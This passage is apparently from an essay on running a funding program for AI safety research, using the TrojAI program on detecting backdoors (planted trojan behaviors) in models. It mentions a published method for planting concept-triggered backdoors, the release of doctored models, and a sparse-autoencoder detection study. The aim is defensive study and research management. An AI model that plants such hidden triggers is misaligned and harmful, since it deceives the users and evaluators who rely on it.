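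A program can't avoid improving commercial products just by choosing a defensive topic. One TrojAI team developed a way to remove planted behaviors by merging a model's layers, which also cut the number of parameters by up to 15 percent without losing accuracy. The gain is small, but companies want cheaper models. Commercial demand makes a result easier to hand over, and that demand often exists because the result improves the product. A manager who refuses everything with commercial side benefits will be left with results that nobody is eager to adopt.

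A better test is how much sooner the program would bring about each effect. If a result is mainly useful to a lab's product team, the lab will probably produce it anyway, so the program adds little to either safety or capability. If it is mainly useful to outside checkers, the program might bring the safety benefit forward by years and the commercial one by a few weeks. These estimates are guesses, but writing them down before the award is better than arguing about them after publication.

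For the hypothetical program, helping attackers is a bigger worry than helping products. Keltin Grimes, a member of one of TrojAI's test teams, and colleagues published a way to plant behaviors that respond to a concept, such as computer science, instead of a fixed phrase. Testers and saboteurs both need techniques like this. After the first round, NIST also published models it had withheld, which helped other researchers but gave attackers something to practice against. The hypothetical program could publish its scores and a general description of its tests, share the doctored models with vetted researchers, and keep the final exam secret so that an evaluator can reuse it. However, fewer outsiders could then check the program's claims.

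### Failures that teach something

Most of the hypothetical program's projects will fail, so what it learns from them matters. Russell, the acting head of ARPA-H while it was being set up, argues that ARPA agencies should aim for "intelligible failure," meaning failure that people can learn from. He distinguishes technical failures from mistakes. A sensible project can fail for technical reasons, and an agency with no technical failures might have made the mistake of taking too little risk. He wants agencies to record managers' predictions, estimate each project's risk, track how often projects fail, and hold post-mortems.

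Without such records, an agency can learn very little from its hit rate. An agency that ran 20 programs with a 5 percent chance each would have no successes 36 percent of the time, and nobody could distinguish it from an agency that chose badly. Predictions about smaller steps help more because they can be checked sooner. Before the nine-month check, the manager, the reviewers and the team could each write down the chance that the team will pass. Comparing these predictions with the results across enough projects would show whose judgment was reliable.

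The result of a failed check also needs explaining. Suppose a team's tool finds only 4 of the 20 planted behaviors. The program needs evidence that can separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause | What the program should have kept |
|---|---|
| The behaviors leave no trace in the weights | Other weight-reading teams' results on the same 20 models |
| The software has a bug | The tool's score on a few easy models that any working version should solve |
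| The tool suits only one way of planting behaviors | The recipe for each test model, and the score for each recipe |
| The team ran out of time | A dated log of what it tried |

A small study in TrojAI shows how a control can prevent a false discovery. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon wanted to know whether a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Google DeepMind's team later gave lower priority, could isolate a planted behavior triggered by the word "playfully." They compared the patterns that became active in a doctored model and a clean one, with and without the trigger. At several layers they found the kind of difference they had hoped for. But the same difference appeared when they tried "talkative," an ordinary word that triggered nothing. They concluded that they had no evidence of a trojan feature, though they said autoencoders might still be able to learn one and suggested using more knowledge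 of the behavior in training.

Keeping records like these makes an agency easier to attack politically. Russell points out that critics can't attack an agency for what it isn't set up to know, and that an ARPA has few permanent staff to defend it. A charity faces fewer hostile legislators, so it has less excuse for not keeping records. It should also examine its successes, because post-mortems that cover only failures will miss results that were lucky or came from an easy test. TrojAI's testers checked the four perfect scores by trying the same detectors on less reliable triggers.
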